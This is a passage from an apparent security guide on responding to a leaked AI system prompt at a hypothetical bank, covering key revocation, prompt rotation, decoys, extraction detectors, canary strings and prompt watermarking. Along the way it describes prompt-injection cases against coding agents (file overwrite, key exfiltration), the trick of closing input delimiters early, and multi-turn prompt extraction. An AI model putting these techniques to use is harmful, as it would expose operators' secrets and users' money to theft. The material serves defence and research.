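The prompt helped by leading the researcher to the tool, but it wasn't necessary. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how a second team misused the same tool, and doesn't mention a leaked prompt. That team's instructions called the tool "Read Page", not its internal name. HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025) describes how a third team got a key out of Windsurf through its web search function, and doesn't mention a leaked prompt either.

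This isn't conclusive, since either team might have read the prompt and not thought it worth reporting. But the tool would have been dangerous even if the prompt had stayed secret. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Google's coding tool Antigravity inherited the same flaw from Windsurf. Tenable suggested that Windsurf ask for the user's approval before the agent uses the tool.

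Inside knowledge may have mattered more in a different Windsurf flaw. HiddenLayer's *Path Traversal in File Tools Allowing Arbitrary Filesystem Access* (2025) describes an injection that made the agent read and overwrite a file outside the developer's project. The malicious text appears to imitate the format in which Windsurf tells the model about the user's computer, and it names the tool for writing files. A leaked prompt could have supplied both details, but HiddenLayer doesn't explain where they came from, so an assessor can't be sure that a leak helped.

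### Why published scores disagree

Security teams often grade vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. It might seem easier for Example Bank to borrow a score from a similar case than to make its own assessment. EmailGPT shows why that wouldn't work well:

| Source | Version of the system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alshehri | 3.1 | 6.5 (medium) |
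| CVE record | 4.0 | 8.5 (high) |
| INCIBE | 3.x | 9.1 (critical) |

All three scores describe the same flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), the official record, gives the middle score and repeats the 6.5. *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the highest.

Some of the disagreement comes from small differences in assumptions. Alshehri's score is for an attacker on a nearby network. HiddenLayer's score for the theft of a key from Windsurf is 7.5, based on the same ratings except that the attacker can be anywhere on the internet.

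The official record covers whether anyone has used the flaw separately from these numbers, in an entry from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In June 2024, CISA listed no known exploitation and rated the technical impact as partial.

Example Bank should therefore write down the reasons for each grade. If the record reads "Medium, because customers don't have to confirm new payees", the payments team can see what to fix, and the next assessor can see when the grade is out of date.

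## What rotating the prompt achieves

After grading what leaked, Example Bank has to decide what to replace. "Rotating the prompt" can mean four actions, and if the bank only rewrites the text, whoever extracted the prompt may still have a working key.

| Action | What it defeats | What it leaves open | How soon the bank must do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke exposed keys | Any further use of those keys | Harm already done, and keys the bank overlooked | Within minutes |
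| Move exposed rules into code | Attempts to talk the model out of a rule | Harmful requests that the rule allows | Before the affected feature comes back |
| Reword the prompt | Attacks that depend on exact phrases | Attacks that depend on meaning, and a second extraction | After testing, often within days |
| Replace canary strings and version markers | Confusion between an old leak and a new one | The leak itself | When the new prompt goes live |

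### Revoking the key

Deleting a key from the prompt doesn't revoke it. The payment system has its own list of valid keys and will accept EB-EXAMPLE-4471 until somebody removes it from that list.

Organisations often remove leaked text but leave the key it contained working. In July 2025, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally published code on GitHub containing a key to at least 52 of xAI's language models. The code soon disappeared, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the leak.

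A contractor for CISA exposed keys to Amazon's cloud service in the same way. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the contractor's GitHub account went offline shortly after the warning, but the keys stayed valid for another 48 hours. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days*, Ayrey describes another key in the same files that still worked two days after the press report. Example Bank should therefore list every secret in the leaked text, not only the one the finder mentioned.

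Two larger measurements suggest that these delays are common. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) tracked working keys that websites had exposed and found that they stayed public for 12 months on average, and that their number fell by only 10% in the first month. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, reports that 64% of the valid secrets it detected in 2022 still worked four years later. Neither measurement concerns system prompts specifically, but a stolen key works the same way wherever it was found.

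GitGuardian blames the fear of outages, because revoking a key that several programs use may break all of them. The bank can reduce this risk by having its programs fetch the key from the secrets store, so that staff can change it in one place. After revoking the old key, staff should end any sessions opened with it, then try using it to make sure the payment system rejects it.

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* also makes revocation the first step, and says it may be enough to solve the problem. Old copies of the prompt may still contain the revoked key, but it no longer gives anyone access.

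### Enforcing the exposed rules

Example Bank already enforces its transfer limit in code, as OWASP recommends, so the leak of the limit needs no action. If the model alone had enforced the limit, the bank could have switched off `make_transfer` until code to enforce it was ready.

But a payment of £1,900 to a thief is under the limit. The assessment found that customers didn't have to confirm new payees, and rewriting the sentence about the limit wouldn't fix that, so the bank also needs to add a confirmation check.

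A leaked fraud rule is harder to repair, because fraudsters can coach victims to avoid it even if the bank rewords it. The bank has to change what it checks. For example, the payment program could hold an unusually large transfer to a new payee, whatever the customer has said in the chat.

### What new wording can break

Some attacks depend on the exact text of the system prompt. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes an application that puts the user's message in curly brackets and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows this can close the brackets early, so that the rest of the message appears to be outside them. If the developer switches to different markers, this attack may stop working.

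Other attacks need only the prompt's general meaning. Some of the researchers who misused Windsurf's web-reading tool did so without using its internal name, so renaming `make_transfer` might not stop an injection that asks the assistant to send money.

Rewording the prompt also doesn't fix the weakness that allowed the extraction. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reported that Kevin Liu's original message no longer worked two days after it extracted Bing Chat's prompt, but a different method soon recovered the prompt again. Liu suspected that Microsoft had only adjusted a content filter. Microsoft called the rules part of an evolving list, but didn't tie any particular edit to the leak.

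An attacker who has the old prompt may not need to extract the new one, because the product still has to do the same job and most of its instructions have to keep their meaning. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, found the Claude 4 prompt nearly identical to the one for Claude 3.7, though Anthropic wasn't trying to make old copies useless.

A hurried rewrite can also make attacks easier. Wang and colleagues tried five ways of telling GPT-3.5 to treat the user's marked text only as something to summarise. They drew the markers from the same list each time, but prompt injections succeeded in 21% of attempts with the best wording and 95% with the worst, which sounded very strict and announced a "valid input zone" in capital letters. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the bank shouldn't expect differences this large today, but it still can't tell whether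 a new prompt is secure from how it sounds.

### How long a new prompt stays secret

Moving target defence, an established idea in network security, means changing a system before an attacker can use what they have learned about it. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) breaks it down into what to change, when to change it and how to choose the next version. The choice has to be partly random, because an attacker could learn a fixed pattern. Ballot (2022) explains in *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* that the changes must be frequent enough that what the attacker learns by probing is out of date by the time they attack.

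System prompts are a poor fit for this defence because probing can be so quick. The agent that Zheng and colleagues built took 4.8 turns on average with closed models. If extraction takes five turns of one minute each and the bank changes its prompt once a day, an attacker who starts immediately after each change has the current version for

$$1 - \frac{5}{24 \times 60} \approx 99.7\%$$

of the day. Changing the prompt every hour would only reduce this to about 92%. To keep the current version from the attacker for half of the time, the bank would have to change it every ten minutes, which would leave no time to test anything.

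This assumes that every extraction succeeds. If each five-minute attempt has an independent chance $q$ of success, and the attacker has time for $N$ attempts between changes, the average share of the time for which they have the current prompt is

$$1 - \frac{1-(1-q)^N}{qN}.$$

A day has room for 288 attempts and a week for 2,016:

| Chance of success per attempt | Prompt changed daily | Prompt changed weekly |
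|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 57% |

Frequent prompt changes help most when extraction is already difficult. A bank whose prompt leaks within five minutes gains almost nothing from changing it daily and would do better to work on an output filter. If each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, daily changes would significantly hinder someone who attacked all day, provided the new version differed in some way that mattered.

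Many people who use a leaked prompt will copy it from a forum rather than extract it again, and they may not notice that it is out of date. Rewording the prompt can spoil a few of their attacks, but these people are also the easiest to stop with a payment check.

### Changing part of the prompt for every request

Some researchers have gone much further and changed part of the prompt each time. Wang and colleagues' method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, chooses a random pair of markers for each request. It puts one before the user's message and one after it, and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Even an attacker who knows the whole list of markers doesn't know which pair will come next.

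To build the list, the researchers tested 100 pairs against 20 strong attacks and kept the 20 pairs that did best. A language model then wrote variations on these, and repeated rounds of testing produced 84 pairs. Long markers with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked better than single symbols or emoji.

Let $n$ be the number of pairs, and let $r$ be the average chance that an attack succeeds when the attacker guesses the wrong pair. If a correct guess always succeeds, the overall chance is

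$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}r.$$

With 84 pairs and an $r$ of 5%, $P$ is about 6.1%. Adding more pairs can't bring it below 5%, because the remaining attacks work without knowledge of the markers. In tests with 1,200 attack messages, the success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. The tests didn't include a run of the same messages with one fixed pair of markers, so these figures don't show how much the randomness contributed.

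Another weakness of a fixed list is that a leaked pair will eventually come up again. An attacker who used one leaked pair in 84 requests would have about a 63% chance of matching it at least once. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore generate a new pair for each request from the time, the session and a random number, so a leaked pair is useless in the next request.

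They compared the two approaches on Llama 3.3 70B and, for one attack, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What they measured | Markers from the list | New markers each time |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a disguised injection, Llama | 88% | 38% |
| Success of the same injection, DeepSeek | 45% | 38% |
| Markers leaked by an attack containing false markers, Llama | 47% | 0% |
| Markers leaked by a request to repeat them, Llama | 100% | 100% |

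The improvement on Llama is too large to be luck, but the one on DeepSeek could easily be. Neither result measures what the bank would gain by making leaked information out of date, because the attack messages were fixed texts that didn't reuse markers from earlier replies. The new markers may have worked better on Llama simply because their format separated the user's text more clearly.

The fall from 47% to zero is also hard to interpret. Dorzhiev and Liu explain that the new markers don't match anything in the attacker's message. Some of the earlier "leaks" may therefore have been the model repeating the attacker's own text.

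The last row matters most for prompt extraction. A model that will repeat its markers on request may also repeat the instructions next to them, and those instructions don't change between requests. Random markers can limit some injections, but they don't keep the fraud rule secret.

### Replacing canary strings and version markers

Once a canary string has appeared online, the bank learns very little from finding it again, because every copy of the old prompt contains it. The bank should put a new string in the next version, add that string to its output filter at the same time, and record which string belongs to which version.

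Since a paraphrased leak may omit the string, the bank could also mark each version with a harmless detail that is more likely to survive. For example, version 5 might explain the transfer limit with an example payment of £1,340, and version 6 with one of £1,460. If a leaked text mentions £1,460, it probably came from version 6.

Putting a different string in the prompt for each conversation would let the bank trace a leak to an account. The string should go near the end, because model providers often save time and money by reusing their processing of an unchanged opening. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that Anthropic puts the date, which changes, near the end of its prompt, and thought this made sense for the same reason. An attacker who extracts the prompt from two accounts can defeat the tracing by comparing the copies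 and deleting whatever differs.

### What the differences reveal

Attackers can compare versions of a prompt too, and the changes may reveal what the organisation is worried about. Willison compared Anthropic's prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new passage against reproducing song lyrics in the later one. The passage appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

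In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) noticed that a short entry on sensitive financial details had become much longer, with exceptions for rent, bills and savings goals. Breunig inferred that such requests had caused enough incidents to justify a rewrite.

These are guesses about Anthropic's motives, and comparing versions doesn't always suggest a clear motive. Anthropic also removed guidance against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude, and Breunig could only speculate about why. But the comparison takes little effort. Willison has a program that checks Anthropic's published prompts every day and uses another company's model to summarise the changes.

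If Example Bank added a line such as "Never pay a new payee named in an uploaded invoice," an attacker with both versions of the prompt would learn that invoices had probably worked as an attack, and might try another kind of document that the line doesn't cover. The bank should instead put the check in the payment program, where it covers every document and doesn't appear in the prompt.

Deletions can be just as revealing. GitHub warns that people with an old copy of some code can compare it with the cleaned version and quickly find the removed secret. This is another reason to revoke a key before deleting it.

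### A safe rotation at Example Bank

The leaked text came from version 3 of the bank's prompt, but the live version, version 4, contains the same key. Staff have already revoked the key. They now find the conversation that extracted the prompt and fix whatever allowed it, perhaps by adding an output filter. The payments team makes its system accept requests only from the bank's own computers and adds a screen where customers confirm new payees.

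Next, the product owner drafts version 5, removing the key and replacing the canary string. Most of the other text can stay. Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* advises developers to add warnings about extraction only when absolutely necessary, because the extra complexity can make the model worse at its main task. It suggests trying output screening first.

The testers run the messages that extracted the old prompt against both versions, then the usual extraction attempts and ordinary questions. They should also check that when a customer has to confirm a payee, the assistant explains the new confirmation screen rather than saying the transfer has failed.

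The bank can then use version 5 in 5% of new conversations, increasing to 25% and then to all of them. If it has 10,000 conversations a day, the first stage covers 500 a day, and a fault that affects 1% of conversations should appear about five times. The wording should go out in stages, but the new payment checks must apply to every customer at once, or an attacker could keep opening conversations until one lacked them.

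The bank also needs a version to return to if version 5 fails. The team should prepare and test a copy of version 4 without the key, because the original would put the key's text back in the prompt. The team should also make sure that returning to this copy doesn't change the payment system. If an automatic process also restored the old payment settings, it might make the key valid again and remove the confirmation screen.

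Finally, the bank retires the old copies. An old version of the mobile app, a test server or a developer's laptop may still contain version 4. GitHub warns that a developer with an old copy of the code can accidentally restore deleted material by submitting their next change. The bank should replace these copies and block the automated release process from using retired versions, while keeping one restricted copy as evidence.

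### What a study of rotation would have to measure

No published study appears to compare attacks before and after an organisation rotated its prompt. The documented cases don't show what rotation achieves either. Microsoft blocked at least one extraction method, but it is unclear whether it also reworded the prompt because of the leak. xAI changed Grok 4's prompts quickly in July 2025, as Willison recorded, but it was responding to Grok's behaviour, not a leak.

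After somebody leaked the prompts for v0, Vercel's tool for building applications, the company's chief technology officer said it had once been "paranoid" about protecting them but had since given that up. Willison's *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0* quotes the explanation that a prompt is of little use without the models, tests and interface around it. That may be true of copying a product, but a bank can't use it to judge whether a reworded prompt would stop an attack.

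Counting attacks before and after a rotation could mislead. Attempts may surge when a prompt appears online and fall as people lose interest, so a rotation in the second week could seem to work even if it did nothing. A better study would use a test assistant with invented accounts and randomly divide the attackers into three groups:

| Prompt the assistant uses | Prompt the attacker has | What the group represents |
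|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | A leak with no rotation |
| New | Old | A rotation before anyone extracts the new prompt |
| New | New | A rotation after someone has extracted it |

The assistant would have the same tools and payment checks in every group, and each attacker would get the same number of messages. An attack would succeed if the assistant sent money to an account the customer hadn't approved. The attackers wouldn't know whether their copy of the prompt was current, and the assistant would block attempts to extract a new one.

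The gap between the second and third groups would measure what the bank gains by making the attacker's copy out of date. The gap between the first and third would show whether the new wording itself was easier or harder to attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attackers' success rate from 30% to 20%, the study would need about 290 independent attackers in each group. The study could use AI agents to reach that number, though the result would then apply mainly to attackers who work as those agents do.

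## Monitoring for attacks that follow a leak

Rotating the prompt doesn't remove the copy on the forum, so Example Bank also has to watch for people who use that copy. Suppose the bank renames its transfer tool from `make_transfer` to `send_payment` in the next version of the prompt. Anyone who then uses the old name or the revoked key has probably seen the leaked text.

The bank can watch for three kinds of activity. A company whose value lies in its prompt, such as the essay company, also needs to look for copies of its product.

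| What to watch for | Data needed | Detection rule | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed extraction | Messages, unfiltered replies, account and prompt version | A reply contains a current canary string or confidential wording, or a detector flags the conversation | Withhold the reply and have someone read the conversation |
| Reuse of the leaked text | Messages and the text of uploaded documents | The text contains the old tool name, the revoked key or a distinctive old phrase | Pause payments in that conversation and check where the text came from |
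| Misuse of tools or limits | Every tool call with its inputs and result, and the payment log | A program tries the revoked key, or several customers pay the same new payee soon after uploading a document | Hold the payments and contact the customers outside the chat |
| Copies of the product | Dated answers from both products to the same questions | The rival's product reproduces a hidden marker, or its answers are unusually close | Save the evidence and consult a lawyer |

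CoSAI recommends recording prompts, content-filter results and tool activity. The bank should give all the records from one conversation the same session number. Otherwise, it may see a suspicious invoice in one log and a payment in another without realising that they came from the same conversation.

The response should also depend on where the leaked text appears. A customer who pastes it into the chat and asks whether it is real has done nothing wrong. An invoice that names a bank's internal tool is suspicious, but the customer who uploaded it may be the intended victim. The bank should therefore hold the payment and warn the customer rather than lock the account.

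### Turning the leaked details into decoys

A decoy is something fake that ordinary users have no reason to touch. The revoked key makes a good one because attackers will find it in the leaked prompt. The payment system only has to reject the key and record who tried it. Before relying on this alarm, the bank should check that none of its test servers still use the key.

The bank should take the old tool name, `make_transfer`, off the assistant's tool list, reject any call to it and search incoming text for it. The name is ordinary, so an assistant that still had it on its list might use it to pay a customer's rent. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, added fake tools with blatant names, such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, to an agent's tool list so that an agent working normally wouldn't call one by accident.

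AgentShield also plants fake credentials and checks the inputs to real tools against lists of approved values. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised an alarm in 117 of the 129 attacks the agent obeyed, and in none of 485 ordinary tasks. Elsewhere the paper gives a success rate that implies only about 51 successful attacks in the same number of runs, so it may use two definitions of success. The approved-value check fired 120 times and the fake tools only 15 times, so a decoy name can add to the bank's payment checks but shouldn't replace them.

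Differences in formatting can defeat such checks. When Rassul and Rashid tested attackers who knew about the defence, 5 of the 17 successful attacks on Llama 3.3 escaped detection because the model had put spaces in a bank account number, so it no longer matched the list. Example Bank should remove spaces before it compares account numbers.

A legitimate AI agent may also trigger a decoy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) is therefore too confident when it treats any call to a decoy tool as a confirmed attack because no harmless request leads to one. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate AI agent the correct key to a service and planted a fake key on a debugging page. The agent fetched the page, chose the fake key over its own and lost its access. This was a single run with a small model, but it is a warning for a bank whose customers may send AI agents to deal with it.

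Ghifiardi also ran a controlled experiment with an attacking agent, using 20 sessions for each version of the service:

| What the debugging page contained | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| A real key | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing, because the page was gone | 0 | 0 |
| A fake key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the real key provided all the prevention, and the decoy added detection. In a separate trial, an agent ignored decoys placed elsewhere because it could still reach a real key. Example Bank should therefore finish revoking its keys before it sets up decoys.

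When someone used the fake key, Ghifiardi's service blocked them for 15 minutes. A short block like this suits evidence that is strong but not conclusive, because it gives staff time to investigate and does little harm if the alarm is false.

### How AdvGuard detects repeated extraction

Decoys detect people who use the old prompt. To detect people who are trying to extract the new one, the bank could use a system such as AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues built for attackers who spread their questions over a conversation. It checks each message before the message reaches the model:

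1. A classifier scores the message by itself, from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard can block it if the score is above 0.8. This catches obvious requests for the prompt.
2. If the message passes, AdvGuard turns it into an embedding and finds the most similar earlier message in the session. If the two are similar enough, it links them. Over time, the links form a graph in which an attacker's reworded questions join into a large group.
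3. A statistical filter looks for groups with unusually strong links.
4. A graph neural network, a model that learns from patterns of connections, decides whether the group looks like extraction. If it does, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The filter gives each group $C$ a score equal to the sum of the similarities $w$ of its links:

$$s_C = \sum_{\text{links in } C} w.$$

Each message links to at most one earlier message, so a group of 30 has 29 links. If their average similarity is 0.8, the group scores 23.2. A customer who asks three related questions produces two links and a score below 2. Grubbs' test, a standard outlier test, then measures how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the average.

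A high score doesn't prove bad intent, because someone who spends an hour polishing a complaint letter also sends many similar messages. The neural network therefore uses the pattern of similarities within the group. Thirty messages might form a chain, with each one rewording the last, or a star, with all of them resembling a single question. The two groups could have the same score, but the network can learn from labelled examples which patterns usually come from extraction. On one set of real conversations, adding the network reduced the false-positive rate from 6.70% to 3.18%.

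Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard by mixing queries from four kinds of attack into five collections of harmless queries. Attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic. AdvGuard detected between 91.14% and 100% of them and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless queries.

AdvGuard was also tested between two adaptive attackers and four models. Without a defence, the attackers recovered an exact copy of the prompt in 73% to 95% of tests. With AdvGuard, they did so in at most 1%. The improvement is large, but the models were small, and one was GPT-2, from 2019.

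A quick attacker could avoid most of this system because its graph stages start only when a group reaches 30 messages. The extraction agent that Zheng and colleagues built typically needed only a few turns, so it would usually face only the classifier. The classifier alone caught at least 95% of hostile queries in one group of tests but only 69% in the tests with longer conversations.

AdvGuard also doesn't cover attackers who split the work between accounts, or attacks that arrive through planted documents. It doesn't analyze the model's replies, so it can't detect whether an attempt succeeded. It doesn't monitor for later use of a leaked prompt either. A thief who already has the old prompt can hide an instruction in a single invoice without asking the assistant about its prompt.

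### Why most alerts may be false

A false-positive rate of 3.4% sounds low, but attacks are rare. Example Bank has 10,000 conversations a day, or 100,000 in ten days. Suppose 50 of these are hostile, and a detector catches all 50 but also flags 3.4% of the harmless sessions. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{50}{50 + 0.034 \times 99{,}950} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The bank would get about 345 alerts a day, of which five would be real. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 29 hours. Automatically blocking every flagged session would cut off about 340 innocent customers a day.

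The calculation uses a rate per session, whereas Nayan and colleagues measured the share of harmless *queries* that AdvGuard flagged. A session with ten messages gives a detector ten chances to be wrong. If mistakes are independent and a single flag raises an alert, a rate of $f$ per message becomes $1-(1-f)^{10}$ per session:

| False-positive rate per message | Rate per ten-message session | Share of alerts that are real |
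|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 33% |

Mistakes probably cluster, because a customer who words one message oddly may word the next one oddly too. The true rate per session would then be lower than the table shows. AdvGuard flagged no harmless queries in several tests, so 3.4% is close to its worst result. But the bank can't tell which figure applies to its customers until it tests the detector on its own traffic.

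Tests with many attacks hide how often a detector's alerts are false when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated what share of one prompt injection detector's alerts would be real attacks. The share is 89% when one message in 10 is an attack, 43% when one in 100 is, and 7% when one in 1,000 is. The same calculation gives less than 4% for Example Bank, where one session in 2,000 is hostile.

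The share of alerts that are real also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 11.7% of one detector's alerts were real when attacks made up 2% of the traffic and the rest was ordinary. That share fell to 3.9% when the rest consisted of harmless cases that were hard to tell from attacks.

A bank may have many such hard cases. The simplest detector in *PIDS-Bench* gave high weights to the words "internal", "system" and "guidelines", so a customer who asked about the bank's lending guidelines might trigger it.

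### Combining signals

The bank can make alerts more reliable by waiting for two kinds of evidence. Suppose it also checks the model's unfiltered replies for confidential wording, and finds some in 80% of hostile sessions and 1% of harmless ones. If the two signals are independent in harmless sessions, requiring both would leave 40 real alerts and about 34 false ones:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 50}{0.8 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 0.034 \times 99{,}950} \approx 54\%.$$

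Staff would have about seven alerts to read each day instead of 345. In exchange, they would miss ten of the 50 hostile sessions.

The improvement depends heavily on the input detector and the output check raising false alarms independently. A customer who asks detailed questions about the bank's rules might trigger the input detector, and the assistant's accurate answers might then trigger the output check. If 20% of the wrongly flagged sessions also failed the output check, there would be about 680 false alerts instead of 34, and only 5.6% of alerts would be real. The bank should measure this overlap on a sample of flagged sessions before it relies on the two together.

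*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) measured this trade-off with 11,000 extraction messages and 1,000 harmless ones. Vigil, an open-source detection tool that acts on its two most error-prone scanners only when they agree, caught 83.8% of the extraction messages and raised no false alarms. An improved version of another tool, Rebuff, which raised an alert whenever any of its checks fired, caught 98.1% with a false-positive rate of 3.4%. Combining scanners from both tools kept the higher detection rate and reduced the false-positive rate to 1.6%.

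Even Vigil's result of no false alarms in 1,000 messages isn't enough for a busy service. The 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is 0.3%, so it could still raise 300 false alarms in every 100,000 messages.

A weak signal can still be useful if the response is mild. When only the input detector flags a message, the bank could have the assistant decline to answer it. If a second signal appears, the bank could send the session to a person. It shouldn't wait for a second signal when somebody tries the revoked key, because that almost never happens in a harmless session.

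### Canary strings in replies and on the internet

A canary string in a live reply should be one of the clearest signs of a leak, but the check works only if the model repeats the string. Gakh and Bahsi chose extraction messages that had reliably made a GPT-3.5 application reveal its instructions, then added the canary checks from Vigil and Rebuff. In their default form, Vigil's check caught none of the leaks and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of any type. Both tools put the string before the system prompt, and the model repeated the instructions without it, apparently because it didn't treat the string as part of them.

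The researchers then added a sentence telling the model that the canary string was a secret and to include it only if someone asked for the model's instructions. Detection rose to between 41% and 94%, depending on the type of message. Revealing the canary does no harm because its only use is as an alarm. Example Bank should use its own extraction tests to check how often a real leak includes the canary, since a newer model may behave differently.

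The bank can also search for the canary string online. Li and colleagues took some of their test prompts from three public GitHub collections of leaked prompts, and the bank could check such collections automatically every day. It should search for the canary rather than its confidential rules, because pasting the rules into an outside search engine would disclose them to another company.

Both kinds of search miss paraphrases, as they do in an extraction test. If someone posts that the bank's assistant "gets suspicious when you mention a phone call about your savings", the post reveals the fraud rule but contains no matching string. The bank can also search for its own name together with its version markers, such as the payment of £1,460, but someone still has to read the results.

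### Recognising a copied prompt

A rival that steals the essay company's prompt may never publish it, so the company has to look for signs of it in the rival's answers.

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) introduces Prompt Detective, a test for whether another product uses a developer's system prompt. According to *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025), the tester asks both products the same questions several times and converts the answers to embeddings, then averages the embeddings for each product and calculates how similar the two averages are.

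The tester then shuffles the answers to each question between the products and repeats the calculation many times. If the prompts are the same, the shuffled groups should be about as similar as the original ones. If the similarity is as low as the original in only 3 of 1,000 shuffles, then $p = 0.003$, and the tester concludes that the prompts are different.

The test can't show that two prompts are the same. If $p$ is above the chosen limit, the result is "insufficient evidence", which could mean that the rival copied the prompt, wrote a similar one or gave too few answers to reveal a difference. Kröger and Barkett used the method to look for religious bias in altered prompts. On GPT-4o, it missed 4 of 77 altered prompts, even though the alterations were quite obvious.

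If the test finds that the prompts are distinct, that doesn't clear the rival either. The rival may have changed a few lines of the stolen prompt or run it on another model, which could alter the answers. The test is most useful for deciding which rivals to investigate first.

A watermark can provide positive evidence that a product uses a leaked prompt. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a few specially chosen tokens to a prompt so that a secret question makes the model repeat a short, unusual sequence. The owner asks the suspected product the question and searches the answer for the sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, answers averaged 0.99 with watermarked prompts and 0.17 with ordinary ones. The watermark survived attempts to suppress it or optimise it away, and weakened substantially only after changes that made the prompt unusable.

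The researchers didn't test plain paraphrasing, arguing that it would ruin the carefully optimised prompts they had in mind and so make them pointless to steal. That may be true of machine-written prompts that people can't read, but the essay company's four pages are ordinary English, and a rival could rewrite them without losing much. PromptCOS also needs access to the model's parameters, so a company that uses a closed model can't use it.

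Such a company could include an unusual but harmless sample comment in its prompt and watch for it in the rival's marking. A match would be stronger evidence if the company's logs also showed someone from the rival trying to extract the prompt, because similar answers don't show how the rival got the instructions.

### When to stop, and what to store

The leaked prompt may stay online for years, but the bank can't keep staff on alert for that long. There seems to be no standard period for heightened monitoring, so the bank should choose one based on its own logs. Automatic checks for the revoked key and the old tool name use almost no resources and can stay on permanently. The bank should set an end date for reading flagged sessions and storing extra data.

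The bank would be justified in ending them once it has fixed and tested the controls that the leak exposed, and people have stopped using the leaked text for long enough that the gap is unlikely to be chance. If attempts arrive independently at an average rate of $r$ a week, the chance of seeing none for $t$ weeks is $e^{-rt}$. At one attempt a week, three weeks without any would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. At one attempt a month, the bank would need about three months without any for the same confidence.

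This calculation assumes that interest in the prompt doesn't suddenly return. The bank should resume the closer checks if a popular website republishes the prompt, or if the bank gives the assistant a new tool that makes the leaked information more useful.

Storing every conversation during this period would add to the privacy risk of keeping logs. Example Bank would collect 900,000 conversations in 90 days, and if five a day were attacks, they would make up only one in 2,000.

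The bank can check messages as they arrive and keep only the sessions that raise an alert. With the single detector that flags 3.4% of harmless sessions, it would still keep about 31,000 conversations in 90 days, nearly all of them harmless. With two independent signals, it would keep about 670. A more accurate alert therefore protects customers' privacy as well as saving staff time. Staff should delete a session's extra copy as soon as they decide the alert was false.

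The bank could keep all chats for 30 days and run any new detection rules on them before deletion, which would give it time to find attacks that its earlier rules missed. It could keep the records of tool calls for longer, because they show who received money without including everything the customer wrote.

AdvGuard involves a similar trade-off. Nayan and colleagues suggest clearing its graph periodically, for example every 24 hours. This limits how much it stores about each customer, but an attacker who sends only 20 related messages a day would never reach the 30 that its graph stages need.
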